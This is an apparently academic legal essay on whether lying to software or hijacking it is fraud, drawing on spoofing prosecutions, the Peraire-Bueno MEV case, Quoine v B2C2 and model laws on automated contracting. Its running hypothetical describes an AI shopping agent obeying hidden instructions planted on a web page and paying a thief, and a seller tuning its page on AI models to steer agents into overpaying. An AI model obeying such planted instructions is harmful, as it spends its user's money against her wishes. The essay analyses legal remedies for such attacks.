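The falsehood can be implied. In *United States of America v. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu*, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered traders accused of "spoofing", or placing orders they meant to withdraw before anyone could fill them. The traders argued that they had made no false statement, but the judge replied that wire fraud doesn't require one. An order can imply that the person placing it is willing to trade. Two more recent cases show how much such implications depend on the rules of the trading venue.

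### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform that lent money automatically against the value of customers' holdings. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took both sides of a large bet on the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, and then bought MNGO on three other exchanges to push the price up. The winning side of his bet rose enormously in value, and he borrowed against it. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes how he then sold MNGO, which lowered the price and made the other side of his bet gain, and borrowed again. He took over $100 million, effectively everything on the platform. Four days later he posted that these were "legal open market actions".

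A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three convictions. He overturned the two commodities counts because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because they had not proved a falsehood. They had argued that by "borrowing" he implied he would repay, and that he had misrepresented the value of his collateral. But Mango Markets had no terms of use and no rule requiring borrowers to repay, and its software had valued the collateral as its designers intended.

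### Peraire-Bueno and the trading bots

The prosecution of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno came closer to the problem of AI agents, because the traders who lost money had left their software to trade unsupervised. In April 2023, the brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

Ethereum adds transactions to its public record in blocks, which computers called validators take turns proposing. Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets specialists choose and order the transactions. An intermediary called a relay hides a block's contents from the validator until the validator has signed a summary of it. This secrecy protects traders whose bots make "sandwich" trades, because anyone who could see and rearrange those trades in advance could ruin them. In a sandwich trade, a bot spots someone's pending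 purchase, buys just before it and sells just after it at a higher price.

The brothers acquired 16 validators, according to ForkLog. They submitted eight bait transactions, and the bots built sandwich trades around them, according to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026). When the brothers' validator was due to propose the block, it signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents, and the brothers substituted their own transactions. In one trial example, a bot paid $2.3 million in digital dollars for tokens worth $8.25.

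There were people behind the bots. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that one trader, whose company's bots proposed more than 10,000 transactions a day, testified about going to bed with $14 million and waking up with nothing. The other two alleged victims have never come forward, according to FindLaw.

The defence argued from the start that this was not fraud. The *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) describes the alleged victims as computer programs that made pre-programmed trades and never dealt with the brothers. It argues that no false statement altered or could have altered those trades. Prosecutors answered that lying to people for gain is as unlawful on Ethereum as it is by telephone. The jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of the key terms and could not agree on a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025.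 DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that prosecutors wanted a retrial, while the defence compared the case to Eisenberg's.

On 16 November 2026 the judge acquitted both brothers of every charge. She held that the government had not proved any material misrepresentation, and that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She added that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but that this was not enough for fraud. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she cautioned that she was not deciding whether their conduct was moral or broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. The acquittal looks final, because the Supreme Court held in *United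 States v Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that the government cannot appeal a judge's acquittal after a jury deadlocks.

The judge's reasoning suggests that lying to software can be fraud under American law, though headlines about the case could easily give the opposite impression. She asked whether the false data had changed what the relay did, which would be a pointless question if no lie to a machine could ever count. Chowdhary takes her to mean that a lie nobody relies on cannot be material. That would be hard to square with *Neder*, which requires only that a lie be capable of influencing the decision. A narrower explanation, consistent with both rulings, is that the relay's code never looked at the two fields, so nothing the brothers put there could have influenced it.

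Unlike that relay, an AI agent processes the whole page, and a false statement about stock or price could change its choice. The false statement in *Peraire-Bueno* also went to the relay while the loss fell on the bots, whereas Ana's agent both receives the false statement and sends the money. And a shop selling fridges to the public is not a trustless environment without terms of use. The false-fact case therefore looks like ordinary wire fraud, if the fraudster used US wires.

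### Which laws cover a hidden instruction

New South Wales may have the neatest solution. Since 2010 its criminal law has defined deception to include causing a computer to make a response that the person isn't authorised to cause, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone held a false belief or that the defendant made a false statement. The table compares this with the other laws.

| Law | Ground for covering the hidden instruction | Main obstacle |
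|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, Crimes Act | Causing a computer to respond without authority counts as deception | Proving that the author had no authority to prompt the response |
| Japan, Article 246-2 | An unauthorised command to a computer | The payment record must count as false |
| Germany, section 263a | Influencing data processing without authority | The imagined clerk may not be deceived |
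| England, Wales and Northern Ireland, Fraud Act 2006 | The text implies that it comes from the user | A bare command may contain no representation |
| US wire fraud | A scheme that uses a false pretence of authority | The same, and the falsehood must be material |

In a case like Ana's, a prosecution under the Fraud Act could fail for the same reason as a claim for deceit, because hidden text that only gives an order may not represent anything. A prosecutor could argue that the text implies it comes from Ana, but a defendant would answer that courts should read offences narrowly. If two or more people planned the theft together, English prosecutors could more easily charge conspiracy to defraud, which requires an agreement to cause loss by dishonest means and does not require deceit.

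Computer misuse offences may suit a lone offender better. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to carry out an unauthorised act in relation to a computer with intent to impair the operation of a program. The thief would say that Ana's agent chose to visit his page and read it. A similar defence failed in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), in which a teenager sent around five million emails to his former employer's server. The High Court held that someone who sets up a computer to receive emails does not consent to emails sent to disrupt it. By the same reasoning, letting software read web pages isn't consent to text that hijacks it. The American equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to transmit a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and defines damage to include impairing a system's integrity.

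Those offences apply to the thief regardless of what, if anything, the agent believed. A conviction would not automatically return Ana's £600, but an English judge could order the thief to compensate her if the police find him and he still has money.

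## Contracts: the view that what the other side knew should decide

Contract law can help Ana without a prosecution, because a buyer who agreed to a purchase under a false impression can sometimes undo it. Her two main grounds are misrepresentation and mistake. In mistake cases, judges look closely at what the seller knew, which may suit cases involving AI agents better than searching for beliefs inside the software.

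### Misrepresentation and mistake

A buyer can usually rescind a contract if a seller's false statement led her to make it, meaning that both sides return what they received. Even an honest error about the size of a fridge can be enough, though an English judge may then award damages and leave the contract in place. The buyer can lose the right to rescind if she carries on with the contract after learning the truth, waits too long, or wants back something that an innocent person has since bought. She must also show that the statement induced her to agree, so Ana faces the same arguments about reliance as in a claim for deceit.

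The doctrine of mistake covers some cases in which the seller said nothing false, but it is much narrower. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats after seeing a sample, then refused them because they were new and he wanted old ones. The judges said that a buyer who merely misjudges the goods has to pay, even if the seller notices the error and keeps quiet. The trainer could refuse the oats only if the seller knew the trainer thought the contract itself promised old ones. English lawyers still distinguish mistakes about the terms of a contract from mistakes about the surrounding facts.

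Pricing errors are the clearest mistakes about terms. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when he meant the same price per piece. There were about three skins to the pound, so the buyer must have realised the mistake, and he could not enforce the deal. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2005), a Singapore website listed laser printers at S$66 each instead of S$3,854. Six friends ordered more than 1,600 of them, and the website accepted the orders automatically. The court held the contracts void because the friends knew that the price was an error.

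### Why the other side's knowledge might be the better test

In the printer case, the judges looked at the buyers' emails and motive to decide what the buyers knew, and didn't need to ask what the website believed. There is a good argument for doing the same when an AI agent makes the error.

Contract judges already pay little attention to private thoughts. They read words as a reasonable recipient would have understood them, so that people can rely on what others appear to agree to. Someone who knows that the apparent agreement rests on an error doesn't need that protection, whether the error is a clerk's or a program's.

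Evidence of what the seller knew is also easier to find, because a court can read the seller's emails and test results, while it may be impossible to establish why an AI model preferred one shop to another. The approach is also fair to honest sellers, who cannot see inside a buyer's software and might refuse to deal with AI agents at all if any hidden malfunction could cancel a sale.

The weakness of this view is that it still requires someone to be mistaken. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, defines a mistake as a belief that is not in accord with the facts. Ana's agent may have no beliefs, and Ana has none about the particular shop. Judges had to deal with this problem in a dispute over trades between two computer programs.

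### Quoine v B2C2: trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied about 98% of its market-making trades, which come from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders, and the offers on the exchange gradually ran out.

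On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, no longer had enough bitcoin to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Almost no one was selling except a trading firm called B2C2, whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it found too few other orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades B2C2 received over 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms said that a completed order was irreversible.

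Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. The trial judge accepted that they had believed no trade could happen so far from the market price. They held this belief before the trades and did not know about the trades when they happened, so the judge found a human mistake without attributing one to any program. Ana could try the same argument, since she presumably believed that her agent would pay only real shops.

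Four of the five appeal judges held that the customers' mistake did not undo the contracts, because under *Smith v Hughes* a mistake about the circumstances is not enough. The programs had traded at exactly the prices their programming produced, and the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

The majority then considered B2C2's knowledge, because Singapore judges can also grant relief in equity, a more flexible body of rules. Nobody at B2C2 had known of the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at its director, Maxime Boonen, who had written almost all of the software. They asked whether, when he programmed the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. They would also have counted anything he learned between then and the trades, so a programmer who discovers an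 error and leaves the program running to profit from it would fail the test.

Boonen passed this test because he had included the price mainly to keep the software running when it lacked data, and to protect B2C2 if an unlikely trade went through. He had not thought about forced purchases by borrowers. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

The majority confined this reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. AI agents often don't. The trial judge had suggested that the law would need to develop for a computer that could be "said to have a mind of its own". This limit may not matter much to Ana if a person wrote the fake shop's page, since a court can examine that person's knowledge. It would matter if the seller also used an AI agent that worked out by trial and error which phrases made other agents overpay, because there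 might then be no person who knew what the phrases did.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 had sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought this showed that B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as a person looked at the trades.

He objected that the majority's test demands almost impossible foresight, since a programmer would have to anticipate the particular breakdown or believe that only a mistake could ever produce a trade at that price. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", preferred to ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. If the only sensible explanation was a fundamental error, he thought the mistaken party should be able to undo the contract, provided this did not harm an innocent third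 party.

Quoine's carelessness did not change his mind. The same trades could have happened if a mouse had chewed through a cable or a hacker had disconnected the price feed, and he thought the law needed an answer for those cases too.

The majority considered his approach artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through software without checking each deal and had not bargained for a chance to reconsider. Certainty matters in such a market because assets are resold quickly. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

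Mance's test seems better suited to shopping. A fridge is rarely resold several times overnight, so undoing the sale would disturb few other people. His test also avoids rewarding a firm whose programmer never considered how the program might profit from other people's errors. But he relied on equity, and the English cases suggest, on balance, that judges have no equitable power to undo a contract because one side made a mistake. Parliament would probably have to enact his rule before Ana could rely on it.

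### The UN's model law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it later published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. The guide lists no country that has done so, and the UK has not. By comparison, over 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce by July 2024.

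The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Article 5 provides that a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed what the software did. Under article 7, the parties can agree on who an automated system's output is attributed to. Without an agreement, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to produce that output, and an unexpected result does not by itself change this. To identify that person, a court can consider who controlled the system and who benefited.

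Attributing an action to Ana does not settle its legal effect. The drafters considered a general rule for determining the state of mind of someone who acts through software, but left the question to judges.

Article 8 comes closest to the rule that Ana needs. It is optional, so a country could enact the rest without it. It prevents the other party from relying on a system's action if two conditions hold:

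- the person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

This knowledge test resembles the one in *Quoine* but is more generous to the user in two ways. The error doesn't have to concern a term of the contract, and the other party need not have designed anything to exploit it. According to the guide, article 8 can apply when a system works as designed but produces a surprising result, and when a third party interferes with it. If the other party neither knew nor should have known of the surprise, the user bears the risk. The parties can also agree to a different rule, so a marketplace could set one in its terms of use.

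### The American error rule

The 1999 official comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats an electronic agent as a tool and holds the person who uses it responsible for the results.

The Act's error rule, in section 10, is narrower than the Future of Privacy Forum's summary suggests. It protects an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website without a confirmation page can use the rule if she promptly reports the error, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. The rule does not cover Ana, because her own software dealt with the shop and the error was not hers.

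Section 10 leaves cases it does not resolve to other law, including the law of mistake. American law on mistake is more favorable to the mistaken party than English law. Under the *Restatement*, a buyer can avoid the contract if she was mistaken about one of its basic assumptions and the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. But she cannot avoid it if she bore the risk of the mistake, for example because she knew that her knowledge was limited and treated it as sufficient. A seller would argue that this describes someone who lets software spend £600 based on pages she never opens.

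### A European proposal that starts with the consumer

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for law reform, published non-binding model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in May 2025. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely.

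As the institute describes article 22, the test is what the consumer could expect, not what the trader knew. An honest shop could therefore lose a sale because of a fault it could not detect. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this was fair to traders. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the rules might be too rigid and discourage innovation.

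The rules are aimed at malfunction and overreach, so they do not directly address an assistant that works properly but reads a lie. The institute's later work concerns contract terms that businesses could adopt voluntarily. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 working draft that the institute had not yet approved.

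### How Ana would fare

The table applies each rule to Ana's three cases, supposing that it governed her purchase.

| Rule | False-fact case | Hidden-instruction case | Steering case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Ana can undo the contract if the statement induced it | Usually no contract with the thief to undo | No false statement |
| Mistake, as the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal applied it | Probably no help, because the error is about the facts | No help against an innocent seller | No mistake about a term |
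| Lord Mance's test | Probably helps | Helps against the thief, and against an innocent seller only if the error is obvious | Nothing looks like an obvious error |
| Model Law, article 8 | Doubtful, because the purchase is one she expected | As under Lord Mance's test | The purchase is one she expected |
| US electronic transactions Act, section 10 | No error by Ana herself | No error by Ana herself | No error by Ana herself |
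| European Law Institute, article 22 | Doubtful, for the same reason as article 8 | Probably helps, even against an innocent seller | Arguable |

In the false-fact case, Ana's best ground is misrepresentation. Article 8 fits badly because she asked her agent to buy a fridge for £600, and it did. She was surprised because the fridge didn't exist. She can also complain that the shop took her money and delivered nothing, without having to prove that anyone or anything believed a lie.

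The hidden-instruction case usually involves no agreement with the thief, because he promises nothing in return for the £600 the agent sends. Under article 7, a court might attribute the payment to the thief, since he controlled that action and benefited from it. But the guide treats third-party interference as a matter for article 8, which suggests that the drafters expected such actions to still be attributed to the user. Whoever the payment is attributed to, the thief knew that Ana did not expect to pay him.

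The rules disagree most when someone other than the seller wrote the hidden text. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a customer review on an honest retailer's website, and Ana's agent obeys it by buying an expensive freezer. The majority in *Quoine* considered a similar situation, in which one person's falsehood leads another to accept a third party's offer, and said the contract stands if the third party did not know of the falsehood. Article 8 produces the same result unless the order was so odd that the retailer should have questioned it. The European rule would probably release Ana and leave the retailer with the loss. Neither Ana nor the retailer did anything wrong, so what the retailer knew cannot settle who deserves to lose, but a rule based on knowledge does let the retailer trust an order that looks ordinary.

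A seller in the steering case can know a great deal about how its page affects AI agents and still keep the sale. It may have tested dozens of versions of the page on AI models and chosen the one that sold the most £590 fridges. That would be strong evidence that it intended to exploit a weakness in the software, but the law of mistake also requires the right kind of error. Ana's agent agreed to buy a particular fridge at the stated price, and Ana received it. Plenty of people would knowingly pay £590 for that fridge, so a buyer did not have to be mistaken to accept the offer. Ana may believe that she got the best match for her request, but under *Smith v Hughes* a seller may stay silent about that kind of error.

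Article 8 fails for a similar reason, because Ana allowed her agent to spend up to £600. She has a better argument under the European rule, since a consumer might reasonably expect an assistant not to pay £140 extra for a worse fridge. Her most useful right in the UK is to cancel, which most online shoppers can do within 14 days of receiving the goods without giving a reason, whether or not anyone deceived them. But Ana would have to discover the cheaper fridge in time.

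### What a claim against a vanished shop is worth

An obvious objection is that Ana's right is against somebody who has disappeared. By the time she notices that no fridge has arrived, the owner of the fake shop has probably closed the website and moved the money. Rules based on what the other side knew work best against outright fraudsters, who are the people least likely to pay a judgment.

This is a serious objection, but a buyer can sometimes bring a contract claim against someone other than the seller. If Ana's agent paid with her credit card for an item costing more than £100 and no more than £30,000, section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card company liable alongside the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract. The card company is liable only if Ana has a good claim against the shop, so whether it pays her could depend on the rules on misled software.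 The protection may fail if the AI agent's provider or another intermediary takes her money and pays the shop itself, because section 75 requires a link between the card company and the seller.

In England, a fraud victim who rescinds a contract can also claim the money itself, and may be able to trace it into other accounts and recover it ahead of the fraudster's ordinary creditors. A company that has lost millions might pay lawyers to do this, but a £600 loss would not justify the legal fees.

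The objection is also weak when the seller stays in business. A large retailer that overstates a fridge's capacity can afford a refund, and it has reason to correct the page if buyers can return the fridge even when only their software read the claim. But if Ana's agent pays a fake shop by bank transfer, section 75 does not apply, and her only contract claim is against the shop.

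## Securities: protecting investors who never read the false statement

Most people who buy shares never read the company's annual report, just as Ana never opened the fake shop's website. Securities law has dealt with such investors for decades, because a company can mislead thousands of them at once and few see the false statement. In the United States, investors can recover losses caused by a lie that neither they nor anyone acting for them read, and a trader has gone to prison for a scheme that misled other traders' programs. Someone whose AI agent did read the lie seems to have an even stronger claim to protection.

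Securities law protects investors who never read a false statement by relying on something other than the victim's belief. American judges look at how the lie affected the share price, while the rules on market manipulation depend on the signal the wrongdoer sent. The price method is hard to apply to Ana's case because fridges aren't traded on a stock exchange, but parts of it may still help her.

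### An honest price as a substitute for reading

Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942, prohibits schemes to defraud and false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling a security. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A private investor who sues must also prove that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly, that she relied on the statement, and that it caused her loss.

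Investors traditionally proved reliance by showing that they knew of the statement and traded because of it. That made it very hard for thousands of small shareholders to sue together, because American judges allow a class action for damages only if the questions the claimants share outweigh those that differ from person to person.

The Supreme Court considered investors who never read the false statement in *Basic v Levinson* (1988). Basic publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was. In December 1978 it agreed to a takeover at $46 a share, and people who had sold for less after the first denial sued. The Court held, by four votes to two, that judges could presume these shareholders had relied on the denials, without proof that they had read them. It reasoned that in a well-developed market the share price reflects public information, including false information,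 and that most people who trade at that price assume nobody has manipulated it. The Court quoted an earlier judge's description of the market as "the unpaid agent of the investor", which uses public information to value the share for him.

To use the presumption, an investor must show that the statement was public and material, that the shares traded in an efficient market (one whose prices quickly absorb public information), and that she traded after the lie and before the truth came out. The defendant can rebut it by showing that the lie did not affect either the price or the investor's decision to trade. Basic could have shown that the professional traders who set the price knew about the merger talks and ignored the denials, or that a particular shareholder would have sold anyway.

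Justice White dissented, arguing in part that many investors trade because they think the price is wrong. Halliburton, an oil services company, made similar criticisms when its shareholders sued over alleged misstatements, including some about its asbestos liabilities. In *Halliburton II* (2014) the Supreme Court kept the presumption but allowed companies to defeat it before a judge approves a class action if they show that the alleged lie did not affect the share price. Companies usually attempt this with an event study, in which an economist compares the share's movement on a particular day with what general market conditions would predict. In 2021 the Court added that the company has the burden of persuading the judge that the price was not affected.

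The presumption of reliance does not depend on who or what placed the order. An investment fund whose computer buys every stock in an index pays the inflated price just as a human stock-picker does. The presumption matters mostly in class actions, though, and those may become rarer because in September 2025 the SEC dropped its long-standing resistance to companies that require shareholders to arbitrate disputes.

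### Why British index funds lost

Section 90A of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes a listed company liable for false or misleading published information if one of its senior managers knew of the falsehood or was reckless about it. Investors who bought, kept or sold shares can claim only if they did so "in reliance on" the information and their reliance was reasonable. In *Allianz Funds Multi-Strategy Trust & Ors v Barclays Plc* (2024), Mr Justice Leech had to decide whether relying on the share price was enough.

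Barclays ran a private trading venue, known as a dark pool, and told clients that it protected them from predatory high-frequency traders. New York's attorney general alleged in 2014 that Barclays was favouring those traders, and its share price fell. In 2016 Barclays agreed to pay $70 million to settle with the attorney general and the SEC. Investors representing 465 funds then sued in London for about £560 million, arguing that the bank's annual reports had misled the market.

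Of these funds, 241 had no evidence that anyone acting for them had read the reports or a summary of them. Many tracked an index, and some fed the share price into an algorithm. The 241 funds argued that they had relied on the price, which reflected what Barclays had published, and on the bank's legal duty to publish the truth. One Norwegian fund argued that index tracking is based on the assumption that companies disclose accurate information, so it didn't need to name any individual who had relied on anything. This is close to systemic reliance, although the funds did not use the term.

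Leech rejected the argument and ended these funds' claims, worth £332 million, without a trial. He held that Parliament had taken the meaning of reliance from the law of deceit. For an express statement, claimants must have read or heard it, or learned its gist from someone else, understood it in its false sense, and acted on it. He reasoned that if relying on the price were enough, every claimant could meet the reliance requirement and it would impose no limit.

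He found support in section 90 of the Act, which covered false statements in a prospectus and required only that the statement cause a loss. This showed that Parliament could leave out a reliance requirement when it wanted to. The Treasury had also explained in 2010 that somebody who kept shares without thinking about it could not claim. New prospectus rules that took effect in January 2026 largely keep section 90's approach.

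The funds' best objection was that the ruling leaves a large share of investors without this protection, however dishonest the company was, because index trackers held about a third of the UK investment market by the end of 2020. Leech also accepted that there may be no good policy reason to compensate a fund that followed a broker's "buy" recommendation but not one that followed the price, when the same false report influenced both. But he thought Parliament had made that distinction and judges had to respect it.

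This distinction favors Ana, because her agent processed the shop's page and did not merely respond to a price. One remark by Leech especially helps her. He observed that the funds could have brought evidence that a human manager had considered the bank's reports, or "even an AI or computer assessment" of them, but had not done so. This is only a hint, because he didn't need to decide whether such evidence would have been enough, but it would be odd to mention it if a computer's reading could never count.

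### What happened after *Allianz*

Standard Chartered quickly tried to use the ruling to defeat claims by its own shareholders, who alleged that it had concealed the extent of its dealings with Iranian customers. In *Various claimants -v- Standard Chartered* (2025), Mr Justice Green refused to dismiss the claims before trial. Nearly 950 of them, worth £762 million, depended on the share price, according to Stephenson Harwood's *High Court resists early strike out of common reliance claims*. He considered the law unsettled and thought expert evidence about how prices absorb information could affect the answer.

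He had doubts about Leech's view but was not convinced that it was wrong. Hausfeld, a law firm that acts for claimants, explains in *Will the high court embrace the fraud on the market theory?* that one of these doubts concerned omissions. Section 90A uses the word "reliance" for both false statements and omissions, but nobody can read a fact that the company left out. Leech's answer was that an investor complaining of an omission need only have read the report that should have contained the fact.

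Neither dispute reached the Court of Appeal. The Barclays claimants settled in December 2024, according to Travers Smith's *Securities Litigation*. Standard Chartered obtained permission to appeal in July 2025, as McGowan and Lanceley report, but settled that December, according to Woodsford (2025), which funded the claim. English law on price reliance therefore rests on the views of two judges, one of whom rejected it while the other hesitated.

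A ruling from outside securities law may matter more. In November 2025 the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some overseas territories and Commonwealth countries, decided a case between a Credit Suisse company in Bermuda and the Georgian politician Bidzina Ivanishvili. It held that a victim of deceit does not have to prove actual awareness of the false statement, according to RPC's *Statutory securities claims*. English judges don't have to follow the Privy Council, but they usually give its views great weight. The ruling therefore weakens the strict rule from *Leeds City Council v Barclays*, which threatened Ana's claim over the shop's implied promise to deliver.

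RPC leaves open whether the ruling also helps index funds. Leech based his test partly on what Parliament meant by "reliance", so a court could accept the Privy Council's view of deceit and still hold that section 90A excludes investors who relied only on a price.

The ruling could be a large step for software. Day points out in *Recent travails of fraudulent misrepresentation* that lawyers use "reliance" for three separate questions: whether the claimant was aware of the statement, whether she believed it, and whether she acted on it sufficiently. *Hayward v Zurich* had already removed the need for belief. If English judges now drop awareness too, the remaining question is whether the statement affected the decision to pay, and a program's decision can meet that test about as well as a person's.

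### Judging the signal that someone sent

Spoofing, the practice at issue in *Vorley*, misleads a market without any published statement. Congress banned it in commodity markets in 2010. Prosecutors must prove that the trader already meant to cancel the order when he placed it, but they don't have to prove that anyone believed the order was genuine.

Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under this provision, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2017). In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Ripple describes one of his trades in copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper later at a fixed price. Coscia's software offered five contracts for sale slightly above the market price. It then placed much larger buy orders at rising prices, so that demand seemed to be surging, and the five contracts sold. Next, it placed an order to buy five contracts back at a lower price, and then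 offered 184 for sale so that the market seemed flooded. The price dropped, the software bought its five contracts, and it cancelled the large orders. The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times over ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

The programmer who built the software testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy", which he understood to mean provoking other trading algorithms. Witnesses described how the large orders tricked their firms' programs into treating the market as oversupplied. One firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and another trader estimated that his firm's losses were probably in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

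Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone quick enough could have traded against them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway. The appeal court upheld his conviction and three-year sentence. An ordinary trader may cancel an order if conditions change but is willing to have it filled, whereas Coscia designed his large orders to avoid being filled. On the main Chicago exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones.

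A jury also convicted Coscia of commodities fraud, and the court applied the same materiality test as for wire fraud. Coscia did not argue on appeal that a program cannot be deceived, and the court treated the evidence about tricked algorithms as proof that his deception was material. The same court confirmed in August 2025 that spoofing is fraud. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that three former JPMorgan traders unsuccessfully argued in that case that their orders did not misrepresent an essential element of any bargain.

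European law defines manipulation more broadly. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a version of which the UK kept after Brexit, includes any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. It expressly covers algorithmic strategies that make genuine orders harder to identify. It also covers people who spread false information online without trading, if they know, or ought to know, that it is false.

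On 23 April 2013, for example, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by roughly 1% within a few minutes, and S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered almost as fast once the Associated Press announced that the post was false. Many observers blamed programs that scan the news and trade on certain words, although other programs were probably selling just because prices were falling. An investor whose automatic order sold her shares at the bottom lost money because of a false post she had never seen. Article 12 would not require that she or her software had believed the post, but in practice she had nobody to sue.

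### Lying to a computer and exploiting one

Spoofing law depends on a false signal, so it does not cover every trick that makes a program lose money. In 2012 Norway's Supreme Court acquitted two day traders who had worked out that a broker's pricing program raised its price by the same amount after a small purchase as after a large one. They pushed the price up with small purchases and then sold a larger holding to the program. Norway's ban on manipulation followed the EU rules of the time. The court took the view, in essence, that these were genuine trades that sent no false signal, and that the program set its prices badly.

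A US appeals court made a similar distinction in *SEC v Dorozhko* (2009). In October 2007 a hacker broke into a server holding the quarterly results of IMS Health, a healthcare data company, a few hours before their release. Within the hour Oleksandr Dorozhko, a Ukrainian trader, spent almost all the money in his new brokerage account on options that would pay out if IMS Health's shares fell sharply. The results were poor, the shares dropped 28%, and he made about $286,000 overnight. The SEC alleged that he was the hacker.

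The trial judge thought that hacking might be theft but was not the deception that section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5, requires, because Dorozhko had owed the company no duty to be open with it. The appeal court disagreed in part, reasoning that a hacker who gets in by pretending to be somebody else is being deceptive whether or not he owes anybody a duty. But it doubted that exploiting a weakness in the code was deceptive, as opposed to "mere theft", and sent the case back for a finding on how the hacker had got in. Dorozhko then stopped contesting the case, so no judge made that finding after a trial.

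The decision treats a false identity given to a computer as a lie, which helps Ana in the hidden-instruction case. If the hidden text poses as a message from her, the thief has misrepresented who he is. If it is a string of meaningless characters that makes the model send money, he has exploited a flaw without saying anything false. Most hidden instructions probably fall between these two cases. SKAT lost partly because of the same distinction between being exploited and being deceived.

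### Does any of this work for a fridge?

The *Basic* presumption itself doesn't transfer to Ana's purchase. It works for shares because every share of a given type is identical, they all trade at one public price, and professionals profit by correcting that price when it is wrong. The fake shop sets its own price, and its lie reaches only the agents and people who visit its page. The lie also may not affect what Ana pays. If the same fridge sells elsewhere for £600, then £600 is a fair price, and she loses because the fridge doesn't exist. Event studies measure how far a lie has inflated a price, so they would find no effect here.

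American judges have resisted extending the idea to consumer purchases. In *McLaughlin v American Tobacco* (2008), smokers claimed that false health claims had led them to overpay for "light" cigarettes. The appeal court refused to presume that they had all relied on those claims by paying the market price, because the market for consumer goods is nothing like an efficient stock market.

The reasoning behind the presumption is more useful to Ana. In *Basic*, the Court let investors rely on a market that processes information for them, and Ana's AI agent does this more directly. A court could presume that she relied on a false statement if it was material, her agent processed it, and the agent then paid. The shop could rebut this, much as Halliburton was allowed to, by showing that the statement did not affect the agent's choice. English law already has a similar presumption of inducement.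 Such a rule would help Ana more in the United States because she would not have to prove reliance herself, though the shop might still argue that trusting the software was unreasonable.

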